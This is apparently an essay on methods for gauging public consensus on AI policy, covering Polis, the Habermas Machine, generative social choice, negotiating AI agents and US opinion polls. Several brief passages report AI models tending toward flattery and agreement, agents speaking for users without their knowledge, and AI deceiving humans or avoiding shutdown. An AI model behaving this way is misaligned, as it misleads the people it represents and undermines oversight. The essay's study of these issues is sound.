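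OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method, in which the company compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

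The 80% figure measures agreement between participants and an AI model's reading of the Model Spec, so it isn't evidence that participants agreed with each other. Earlier training on human preferences had probably also influenced that reading. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some of these changes and postponed or rejected others. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also considered changes to higher-authority rules less likely to be adopted, which gave the public the least influence over the firmest limits.

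OpenAI published more of the data in January 2026. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could write their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. It is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

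In a follow-up, 982 participants preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore reflect some of what people want, but they predict one person's choice only modestly.

Public input remains advisory at OpenAI. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec and that staff from several departments approve the final text. It adds that "real consensus is often possible" when people write down the tradeoffs precisely, but it means consensus among employees.

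### What can distort the result

The easiest way to get a high score on Polis is to write something nobody would oppose. If 95% of each group agrees that AI should be safe, that statement scores about 0.90. A specific rule on audits that 70% of each group supports scores about 0.49. An organiser who reads only the top-scoring statements will therefore see many platitudes.

Polis also shows popular statements to more people. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined the software and 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported would get 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejected, if both were equally good at separating the groups. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. The designers included the weighting to help build consensus and make good use of participants' time, since people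 see only some of the statements. But it could also hide an unpopular statement before many people have seen it.

The insurance requirement in Taiwan shows that a specific proposal can do well. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the statement with the highest Polis score combined a prediction that customers would have to pay more with a worry that they would go out less, and 59% agreed with it. The statement was not a platitude, but people can share such a worry without agreeing on a policy. Blair and colleagues suggest that moderators or language models could give platitudes less weight, though someone would then have to decide which statements are platitudes.

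#### Who takes part

Most Polis conversations are open to anyone with the link, so the participants are people who heard about the topic and cared enough to vote. The score offers some protection against uneven turnout because it gives every group equal weight. If the groups in the earlier example had 50 members each, with 70% support in both, Statement Y would still score about 0.48. But people who don't take part can't lower a statement's score, because they don't belong to any group.

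The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection had more than 33,000 participants. The German left-wing movement Aufstehen organised it to ask its early supporters what the movement should stand for, so even unanimity among them would not have shown that Germans in general agreed.

Participants also spend little time on the questions. The typical first visit lasts about four minutes, and only around 8.5% of people are known to return, though weak identity checks may hide some who do. Participants vote on each other's statements but don't have to hear evidence or answer objections, so Polis alone is a poor substitute for deliberation. Its designers present it as a way to map opinions for later stages of a process, which is how vTaiwan used it.

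#### How many groups there are

Polis always sorts participants into two to five groups, so it divides even people who agree on nearly everything and has to fit a population with eight distinct outlooks into five groups. When vTaiwan later used Polis to discuss AI regulation, the software found five opinion groups (Yang and Bachmann, 2025, *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*), which is the most it can report.

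The number of groups changes the scores even when no votes change. If the software split the group of 80 into two groups of 40 with equal support for Statement Y, the statement's score would fall from 0.47 to about 0.33, because the software would multiply three numbers instead of two. A fixed score therefore can't be a general threshold for public consensus.

The groups also depend on the order in which votes arrive, because Polis updates its map during the conversation and starts each update from the previous one. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations. The result matched the number Polis had reported in only 70 of them, and was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are more correct. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that principal component analysis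 is not designed for yes-or-no data, and that clustering can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

Blair and colleagues used approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election to test how much this matters. The centrist François Bayrou was approved by 47% of the voters in the data, and his supporters held varied views, but the Polis score ranked him 11th out of 12 candidates. The researchers then hid some of the votes, following rules like those Polis uses to choose which statements people see. With few votes left, the Polis ranking tended to run opposite to the ranking from complete data. In a typical public Polis dataset, participants have cast only about 15.5% of the possible votes, which is within the range where the score became unreliable.

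Their alternative replaces the single set of groups with one division per statement, between participants who agreed with it and those who didn't. To score a statement, it measures that statement's support on both sides of each division and averages the results. Both versions they tested ranked Bayrou first and were much more robust to missing votes.

The Computational Democracy Project warns that its score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and acknowledges on its page *Opinion Group* that there is "no one 'right way'" to find them. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes. This is sensible, but organisers who can choose among several analyses could pick the one with the most convenient result. They could prevent this by publishing their method before the vote.

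#### Who writes the statements

Organisers in Gelauff's collection typically wrote 23 seed statements before anyone else voted. These seeds influence the map from the start, because people can divide only over statements they have seen. Early participants may never see the statements that others add later.

The designers reply that participants can add statements, which takes some control of the agenda away from the organiser. This is an advantage over fixed surveys like those in Meta's forums, because someone who opposed building more capable models could submit that view for others to vote on. The organiser could still reject the statement as off topic. Across the conversations Gelauff studied, moderators rejected nearly half of all statements participants submitted, although the share in a typical conversation was much lower. Small and colleagues concede that Polis depends on "benevolent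 moderators".

#### Organised voters

Bridging makes it harder to win by numbers alone, so a campaign has to appear to have support on both sides. Supporters of Statement X in the earlier example could create 13 extra accounts that agreed with X, skipped Y and otherwise voted like the small group. If the software placed these accounts in the small group, 17 of that group's 33 votes on X would be "agree". X's score would rise from 0.21 to 0.48, just above Y's.

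People can easily create extra accounts in a basic Polis conversation. The software recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies can return as a new participant. The designers chose easy access over strict identification, although organisers can require people to log in.

Community Notes has more defences. New contributors must rate existing notes before they can write their own, and a note needs at least five ratings before it can get a helpfulness label. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, lists further measures, including software that detects cliques of accounts and a waiting period in which X gathers more ratings for notes that look helpful. These defences work best with a long record of how each account has rated notes, which a one-off consultation on AI would not have.

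For such a consultation, organisers could instead invite a random sample and give each person a single login. This would make fake accounts much harder to create and reduce self-selection. But unlike an open conversation, a closed sample would exclude anyone affected by the decision who was not invited.

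## AI systems that draft group statements or speak for participants

Polis can only rank statements that someone has submitted, so it can't find a compromise that nobody has thought of, but a large language model can write one. The Habermas Machine drafts a single statement for a whole group, while generative social choice produces a short list that covers the main camps. Pluralistic agents negotiate on people's behalf. All three use a model to estimate what people would accept, which makes them fast but means that the result depends on the model's interpretation of the public's views.

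### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind named its system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to each other. Each spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

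One language model then drafts many candidate statements for the group. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the statement that beats every other statement head to head, if one exists.

Suppose statement A supports votes at 16, statement C opposes them, and statement B proposes a trial in local elections. The model predicts these rankings:

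| Predicted ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 2 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |
| B, then A, then C | 1 |

Only one person puts B first, but three of the five prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B wins. The rule can select a compromise that would lose a count of first choices.

After this simulated election, the real participants rank the leading statements and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which participants rank again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers people's preferences instead of eliciting them directly. That is true of the simulated election, though people vote on the few statements it selects.

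The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. For the comparison with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

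A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a group split 3–2 scores 20 points and a group split 4–1 scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one net switch in every five groups. In one cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

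Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so mediation made a difference. It may not have mattered much that the mediator was an AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The machine's drafts reflected minority as well as majority opinions. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, matching that share, and 0.36 in the drafts revised after critiques. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

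Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Views shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for example, but views on Brexit did not shift consistently toward either side. Participants received no briefing or expert testimony, so the assembly tested whether they could find common ground rather than how well informed they were.

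### Later tests and criticisms

These 2024 results come from a system built on Chinchilla, a language model far weaker than today's. A current model trained for the same task might beat human mediators by a wider margin. No independent team appears to have rerun the comparison, but later experiments on related tasks are less encouraging.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities, with or without an AI facilitator in their chat. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in every condition, and participants felt about as well heard without the facilitator (4.5) as with it (4.4). The AI guided a live conversation, so the result is better evidence about moderation than about drafting statements.

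Larger groups are a harder test of fairness to minorities, because a lone dissenter supplies a fifth of the text in a group of five but almost none in a group of a thousand. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave language models 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. The summaries from every model tested were less representative of people who considered their own view a minority view than of everyone else.

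The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied to the study in *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that people's trust in the machine may come from misunderstanding its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. In an earlier version of the system, the designers tried rules ranging from one that weighted everyone equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. These rules can pick different statements from the same opinions, and none of them is neutral.

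Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the paper as arguing that the optimisation target, training data and voting rule each encode a view of what deliberation is for. The same review reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. A system that searches for the statement people will endorse most could therefore skip the exchange of reasons that was supposed to make agreement worth having.

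*Computation and Deliberation*, a critique in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up from the DeepMind team, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy that people build face to face. But it also seems to reduce social pressure, since participants in the 2024 study almost never felt pushed to adopt a particular view.

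### A short list instead of one text

If a public is deeply divided, a single statement may have to leave out what people care about most. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that produces several statements, which can contradict each other. The goal is to give every sizeable group a statement that expresses its whole view.

The method has a mathematical guarantee called balanced justified representation. If there are *n* people and *k* statements, the process matches each statement to *n*/*k* people and guarantees that no group of *n*/*k* or more people is ignored. A group would count as ignored if all its members rated the same alternative statement at or above a certain level, but each was matched to a statement they rated below that level.

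With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. Suppose 20 of the 100 would all give five out of five to "Governments should never allow superintelligence." Then at least one of them must be represented by a statement they would rate five. The other 19 may get statements they would rate lower, and a group of fewer than 20 has no such guarantee.

The process builds the list by asking a language model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It matches that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, removes them from the pool, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. After five rounds, everyone has been matched to a statement.

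This works because all 20 opponents of superintelligence are still in the pool when the process removes the first of them, so there is a statement that 20 people would rate five. The process must pick a statement that does at least as well, so all 20 people it removes in that round rate their statement five. They include at least one opponent, so the process does not fail the group.

Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 Americans, generated five statements, and asked a new sample of 100 how well their matched statement captured their view. Eighty-four answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The result is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it measures how well the list describes people's disagreement, since nobody had to accept anyone else's statement.

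The guarantee assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly. In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the guarantee to imperfect models and show that it weakens gradually as the models' errors grow. They also let organisers limit the total length of the list and divide the space in proportion to support. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the nine get nine tenths of the words. In four tests on drug reviews and a Polis conversation, their version did better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

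Such a list can't meet a requirement for consensus by itself, but it is a good way to check whether consensus exists. If one of five statements demands a permanent ban on superintelligence and 20% of people strongly endorse it, the list shows a large opposing group that a single agreed text could hide.

### Agents that negotiate for people

People who use the Habermas Machine still have to write an opinion and critique a draft for every question. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a less demanding design. An AI agent interviews each person and then argues on that person's behalf in a written discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, after which a separate AI, the Policy Writer, revises a draft policy.

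In the first experiment, language models played the people as well as their agents. The agents held 1,000 open-ended discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. They proposed some specific ideas, including human approval for high-stakes actions and whistleblower protections for agents that report others. But in every discussion, the agents had agreed by the first round in which the Policy Writer could stop.

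The researchers wanted a task with real disagreement, so they asked the agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, and the results varied much more. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

#### Who gets their way

The budget also let the researchers measure influence. They calculated the similarity between a person's preferred budget and the group's by adding up the differences, halving the total, and subtracting the result from 100. For example, if someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80 points.

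Across 5,947 simulated discussions, people got a result closer to their preference if they told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating the preferred budget in numbers also helped, and honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later in a round had more influence. Using logical argument rather than personal stories and emotion made no significant difference.

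Anyone who learns this has a reason to make their agent long-winded and stubborn. If only some people do so, the rest lose influence without knowing why, and if everyone does, the advantage largely disappears and the discussions get worse. In a later survey, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Organisers could set a word limit and a random speaking order, but stubborn agents are harder to rule out because some people really do feel strongly.

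#### What people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues then preregistered a study, publishing their hypotheses before they collected data. Each of the 746 American participants helped set AI safety budgets in three ways and rated their satisfaction.

| Process | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The participant joins the discussion in person, with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
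| An agent interviews the participant and joins the discussion for them | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviews the participant and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in perceived fairness between agents and direct participation was not statistically significant.

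The 68% figure matches the results of a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. Agents recovered 0.8 of 1.5 points, or about 53%, on the ratings in the table, and about 40% on ratings people gave during each process. Agents were clearly better than a single AI, but how much better depends on the measure.

People who participated directly in this study also talked to AI agents rather than to other people. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but none had experienced such a discussion in the study. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

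#### Evidence from a public platform

A platform open to the public has had more trouble representing individuals. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where agents join discussions using a stored memory of their user's views, often without the user knowing. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents' opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

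Users can correct what their agent says, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions did so. The others may have been satisfied, but many may never have looked. A government that counted those opinions as public input could mostly be counting statements that no member of the public had reviewed.

### When agreement comes cheap

The agents in the open-ended discussions didn't have to give anything up to agree. If one wanted human approval for risky actions and another wanted penalties for harmful agents, the Policy Writer could include both, whereas a budget can't give 60% to each of two priorities. Language models also tend towards flattery and agreement. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) lists this tendency among the main risks of using AI in deliberation.

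The Habermolt team suspects that searching for agreement also rewards bland text. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, the team warns that "when agreement becomes the target, it ceases to be a good measure". Low and colleagues tested this by comparing ten ways of producing one statement from the same opinions, across ten discussions. Two AI judges estimated each statement's representativeness, defined as how often a user's agent would prefer it to a standard statement, and scored from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it.

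| Method | Representativeness: GPT / Claude as judge | Ease of acting on it: GPT / Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank the statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement and is told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Both judges rated the agents' choice as more representative and less useful. The specific statement lost more than half its support with GPT as the judge, but only six points with Claude, which rated it nearly twice as useful. A vague statement may therefore be much less useful than a specific one while gaining very little extra agreement.

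There is also evidence that vague wording doesn't win over human opponents. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits in specific cases. If a share *p* of raters think the text permits a case, that case scores 4*p*(1 − *p*), so an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. The text's score is the average across cases.

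Dong and colleagues applied this measure to four Polis conversations, including the one on Uber in Taiwan, and to statements from the Habermas Machine experiments. More ambiguous statements did not get more support across opposing groups on Polis. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer Habermas Machine users strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or stayed neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. The study used AI models in place of human raters, and in a test on university speech policies their scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.48). The results still give good reason to doubt that people with opposing views are as easily satisfied as AI agents.

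People can support a vague text and still disagree about specifics, so some researchers now score a text's quality separately from its support. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, rate consensus statements on how specific they are, whether they give reasons, and whether they acknowledge other perspectives. A statement such as "The minimum wage should be fair" might please almost everyone and still get a low score.

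Questions about specific cases would also help test public buy-in for superintelligence. If people endorsed a text saying that superintelligence must be safe, organisers could ask them whether the text allows a company to train a system that outside auditors can't fully evaluate, or how much delay they would accept for more testing. If their answers conflicted, they would not have agreed on much.

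### Scale and cost

The strongest reason to use these systems is that good deliberation is slow and reaches few people. Tessler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a new system for allocating kidney transplants in the United States. Patients, doctors and experts worked out the difficult trade-offs together, and the result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years, which is too long for AI policy.

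The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes and could not realistically combine a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest having the machine combine that many in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine these statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the results from the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make it easier to see when an opinion was lost.

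This arrangement could also lose minority views. If a tenth of the residents oppose a policy and every table has one of them, each table's statement might mention the objection only briefly, and the next stage might drop it. Seating those 100 people together would give them ten tables and a whole cluster. The team has not yet tested the method at this scale, and warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups could lead to "short, bland statements".

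Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members because each additional person needs a seat, a facilitator and often a payment. Enríquez and colleagues argue that with AI, the cost of adding a person is mostly computing, which has become about ten times cheaper each year for the same quality of output. AI can also translate between participants and help people who struggle to put their views into words. But Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support human discussion, not replace it, because people change their minds and learn to respect opponents by taking part.

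That argument favours the Habermas Machine over agents that negotiate alone. Agents make more sense for decisions that would otherwise get no public input, such as the hundreds of technical ones that no assembly would have time for. Anthis and colleagues also recommend using them to amplify human input rather than replace it.

### Who supplies the mediator

A biased model affects every group that uses it, not just one table as a biased human facilitator would. Enríquez and colleagues note that language models lean towards Western cultural values. Models may also misread people who write in non-standard English or another language. In a simulated election, people whose preferences the system predicts less accurately have less influence on the result, even though the voting rule treats everyone equally.

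DeepMind's researchers checked whether groups in the virtual assembly moved towards a position because the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no evidence that they did. This is reassuring for small groups in the UK discussing subjects like prisons and childcare, but it doesn't show how a model would handle a discussion about the company that made it.

The choice of model can also affect how much influence each participant has. In the budget experiment, people represented by Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those represented by any of the other four models, and people represented by Mistral Large had less. If users had to pay for the model that negotiates better, richer participants could buy more influence.

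AI companies have a further conflict of interest when the question is about AI. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and helped develop pluralistic agents, and its Gemini model served as the Policy Writer in those experiments. If Google used such a system to find out whether the public accepted its next model, it would supply the interviewer, the drafter and the judge of whether people had agreed. There is no sign that DeepMind biased its experiments, but a company could get a convenient answer without falsifying anything, by choosing a question that requires nobody to give anything up or by stopping at the first draft that everyone finds acceptable.

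Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's AI agents could discuss confidential company or government data. This would let people influence decisions that are now made in private, but they could not check whether their agents had received all the relevant information.

Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run an AI mediator. For decisions about AI, an independent body would be a better choice than a developer. It could run the same opinions through models from several companies and publish any differences in the results. It could also require participants themselves to vote confidentially on the final text, so that a model's prediction of their views never counts as their consent.

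## What opinion polls show about agreement on AI

People usually answer opinion polls without a briefing or discussion, so the polls measure what the public thinks now rather than what it might think after deliberating. In the United States, most people are uneasy about AI, and majorities in both main parties support some general rules for it. Support drops or splits by party when a question mentions the country falling behind others or working with them.

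### The headline figures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a national poll alongside the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. A polling firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which is essentially superintelligence, and then chose whether and how companies should develop it. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted developers either to wait until they could show it was safe and controllable or never to build it. Only 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible", which FLI treats as the status quo.

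A year later, the same share of Americans, 64%, thought AI in their country was developing too fast, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll from September 24 to 28, 2026.

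Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A larger share, 86%, supported independent safety standards, while 9% opposed them. People agreed less about where the danger comes from, with 52% more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

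In polls with different wording, more Americans view AI negatively than positively. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, and all five show this pattern. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or harm, 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share is nearly the same in both surveys, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's. A middle option seems to attract mostly people who would otherwise have answered positively.

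### Other countries

Americans are more negative about AI than most. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup studied, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Fear for the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found a similar division, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

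These surveys asked how people feel about AI, not which policies they want. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want governments to prohibit superintelligence, so the results don't mean that people in Asia would reject a prohibition. But American polls alone can't establish worldwide buy-in. Pollsters would have to ask the superintelligence question in India, China and many other countries.

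### Votes on data centres

Voters in parts of the United States have also voted on one aspect of AI, the construction of data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures on the ballot in ten states on November 3 that would restrict construction in various ways. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

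These results match earlier polling. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March survey, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) were common reasons.

A vote has consequences, so it is better evidence of opposition than a survey answer. But these measures concerned buildings, power and water in particular places, not how developers train or release models. A resident who uses AI every day could vote against a data centre next door, and someone who fears superintelligence could vote for one because it would pay local taxes. The places that voted also don't represent the whole country, because the issue had become contentious enough there to reach the ballot.

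### What the 64% contains

FLI calls the 64% in its poll "a strong consensus". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results, including a breakdown of that figure.

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

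In this poll, 64% supported a prohibition and only 16% wanted companies to go ahead under current conditions. That is closer to consensus than it would be if the other 36% were all opponents.

Lifting the prohibition would be much harder to agree on. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe, they would satisfy the 34% who want confirmation first but not the 30% who never want superintelligence. Some of that 30% might change their minds, but opposition on that scale would prevent consensus. The statement's scientific condition could therefore be met long before its condition on public support.

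The 5% figure arguably understates support for the status quo, because another 11% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. In the press release by Hardin, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, even people with ambiguous views and those happy with ordinary commercial development.

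Bryson Gillette asked respondents 16 questions about what AI can already do, and those who scored highest were the most opposed to developing superhuman AI. Among high scorers, 72% wanted to wait to develop it or never develop it, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. This is some evidence that ignorance of AI doesn't explain the opposition. However, the test counted it as correct to say that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who were already worried about AI may have scored higher for that reason.

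### How questions change the answers

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which is called acquiescence bias. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe a classic test in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57% of another group, chosen at random from the same population, agreed that social conditions are more to blame, so either result alone would have looked like majority support.

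FLI's poll shows signs of the same problem. Among people with low knowledge scores, 39% supported "unrestricted development" of advanced AI when they rated it as one approach among several. When the same group had to choose a single position, only 21% wanted companies to develop expert-level AI (AI as good as skilled professionals) under normal business conditions or faster, and 23% wanted this for superhuman AI. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so a majority supported each of two opposite policies.

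The poll's best-known policy results come from the same list of approaches. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both (73 + 64 − 100). A person could want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but respondents did not have to say which they preferred.

A question can also mention only one side of an issue. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the advocacy group Demand Progress published, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous". It gave examples such as developing nuclear weapons and blackmailing users, but mentioned no benefits. In September 2025, 63% of 2,000 adults answered yes, 17% answered no and 20% were unsure. Even someone enthusiastic about AI could answer yes, so the result is weak evidence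 of support for any policy.

Small differences in wording may also affect the results. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology *will cause* the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI *could potentially threaten* human survival, the figure was 73%.

#### Wording effects and sampling error

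The margin of error that pollsters publish does not cover any of these problems. It measures only how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. For a result near 50%, the 95% margin with *n* respondents is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*)

For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. Weighting the sample to match the population usually increases it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults, meaning the variance was 68% higher than in a simple random sample. With the same design effect, the margin for 1,000 people would be 3.1 × √1.68, or about 4.0 points.

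The gap between 41% and 73% is eight times as large. Wording can't explain all of it, because YouGov asked about technology in general and Quinnipiac's poll followed months of alarming news about AI. A split-sample experiment, like Schuman and Presser's, avoids this problem because pollsters give different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of the same sample at the same time.

Pollsters have published few such experiments on AI policy, but comparisons of different wordings suggest that support for some proposals is fairly stable. In 2023, YouGov tried several framings of a question about pausing AI research, and support stayed between 58% and 61%, a range no wider than the margin of error for 1,000 people. Other researchers that year used more neutral wording, with a neutral answer for people with no preference, and estimated support at 51%, which is 7 to 10 points lower.

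#### People who don't know

Without a "not sure" option, a poll can make uncertain people seem to have taken a side. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The AP-NORC poll in September had almost no undecided respondents, but its "too fast" share was only one point higher. People who might have answered "not sure" seem to have mostly chosen one of the other two answers. The finding that most people think AI is moving too fast is therefore among the more reliable ones, at least for the United States.

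### Opinions that people barely hold

Even a carefully worded question can produce opinions that people did not have before the interview. The American political scientist Philip Converse called these non-attitudes. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he analysed interviews held with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people switched sides between interviews with no clear pattern. Converse concluded that a minority held stable opinions and that most of the rest answered more or less at random.

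Some people will even give an opinion on something that doesn't exist. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position.

Many questions about AI policy are just as unfamiliar to the public. Few people had probably considered who should license a frontier model before a pollster asked them. FLI described the technology before asking its questions, so the answers were better informed but no longer showed what people thought without help. Pollsters could test for non-attitudes by asking the same people the same question again a few months later. If 64% supported a rule both times but a third of respondents had switched sides, many of the answers would have been guesses despite the steady total.

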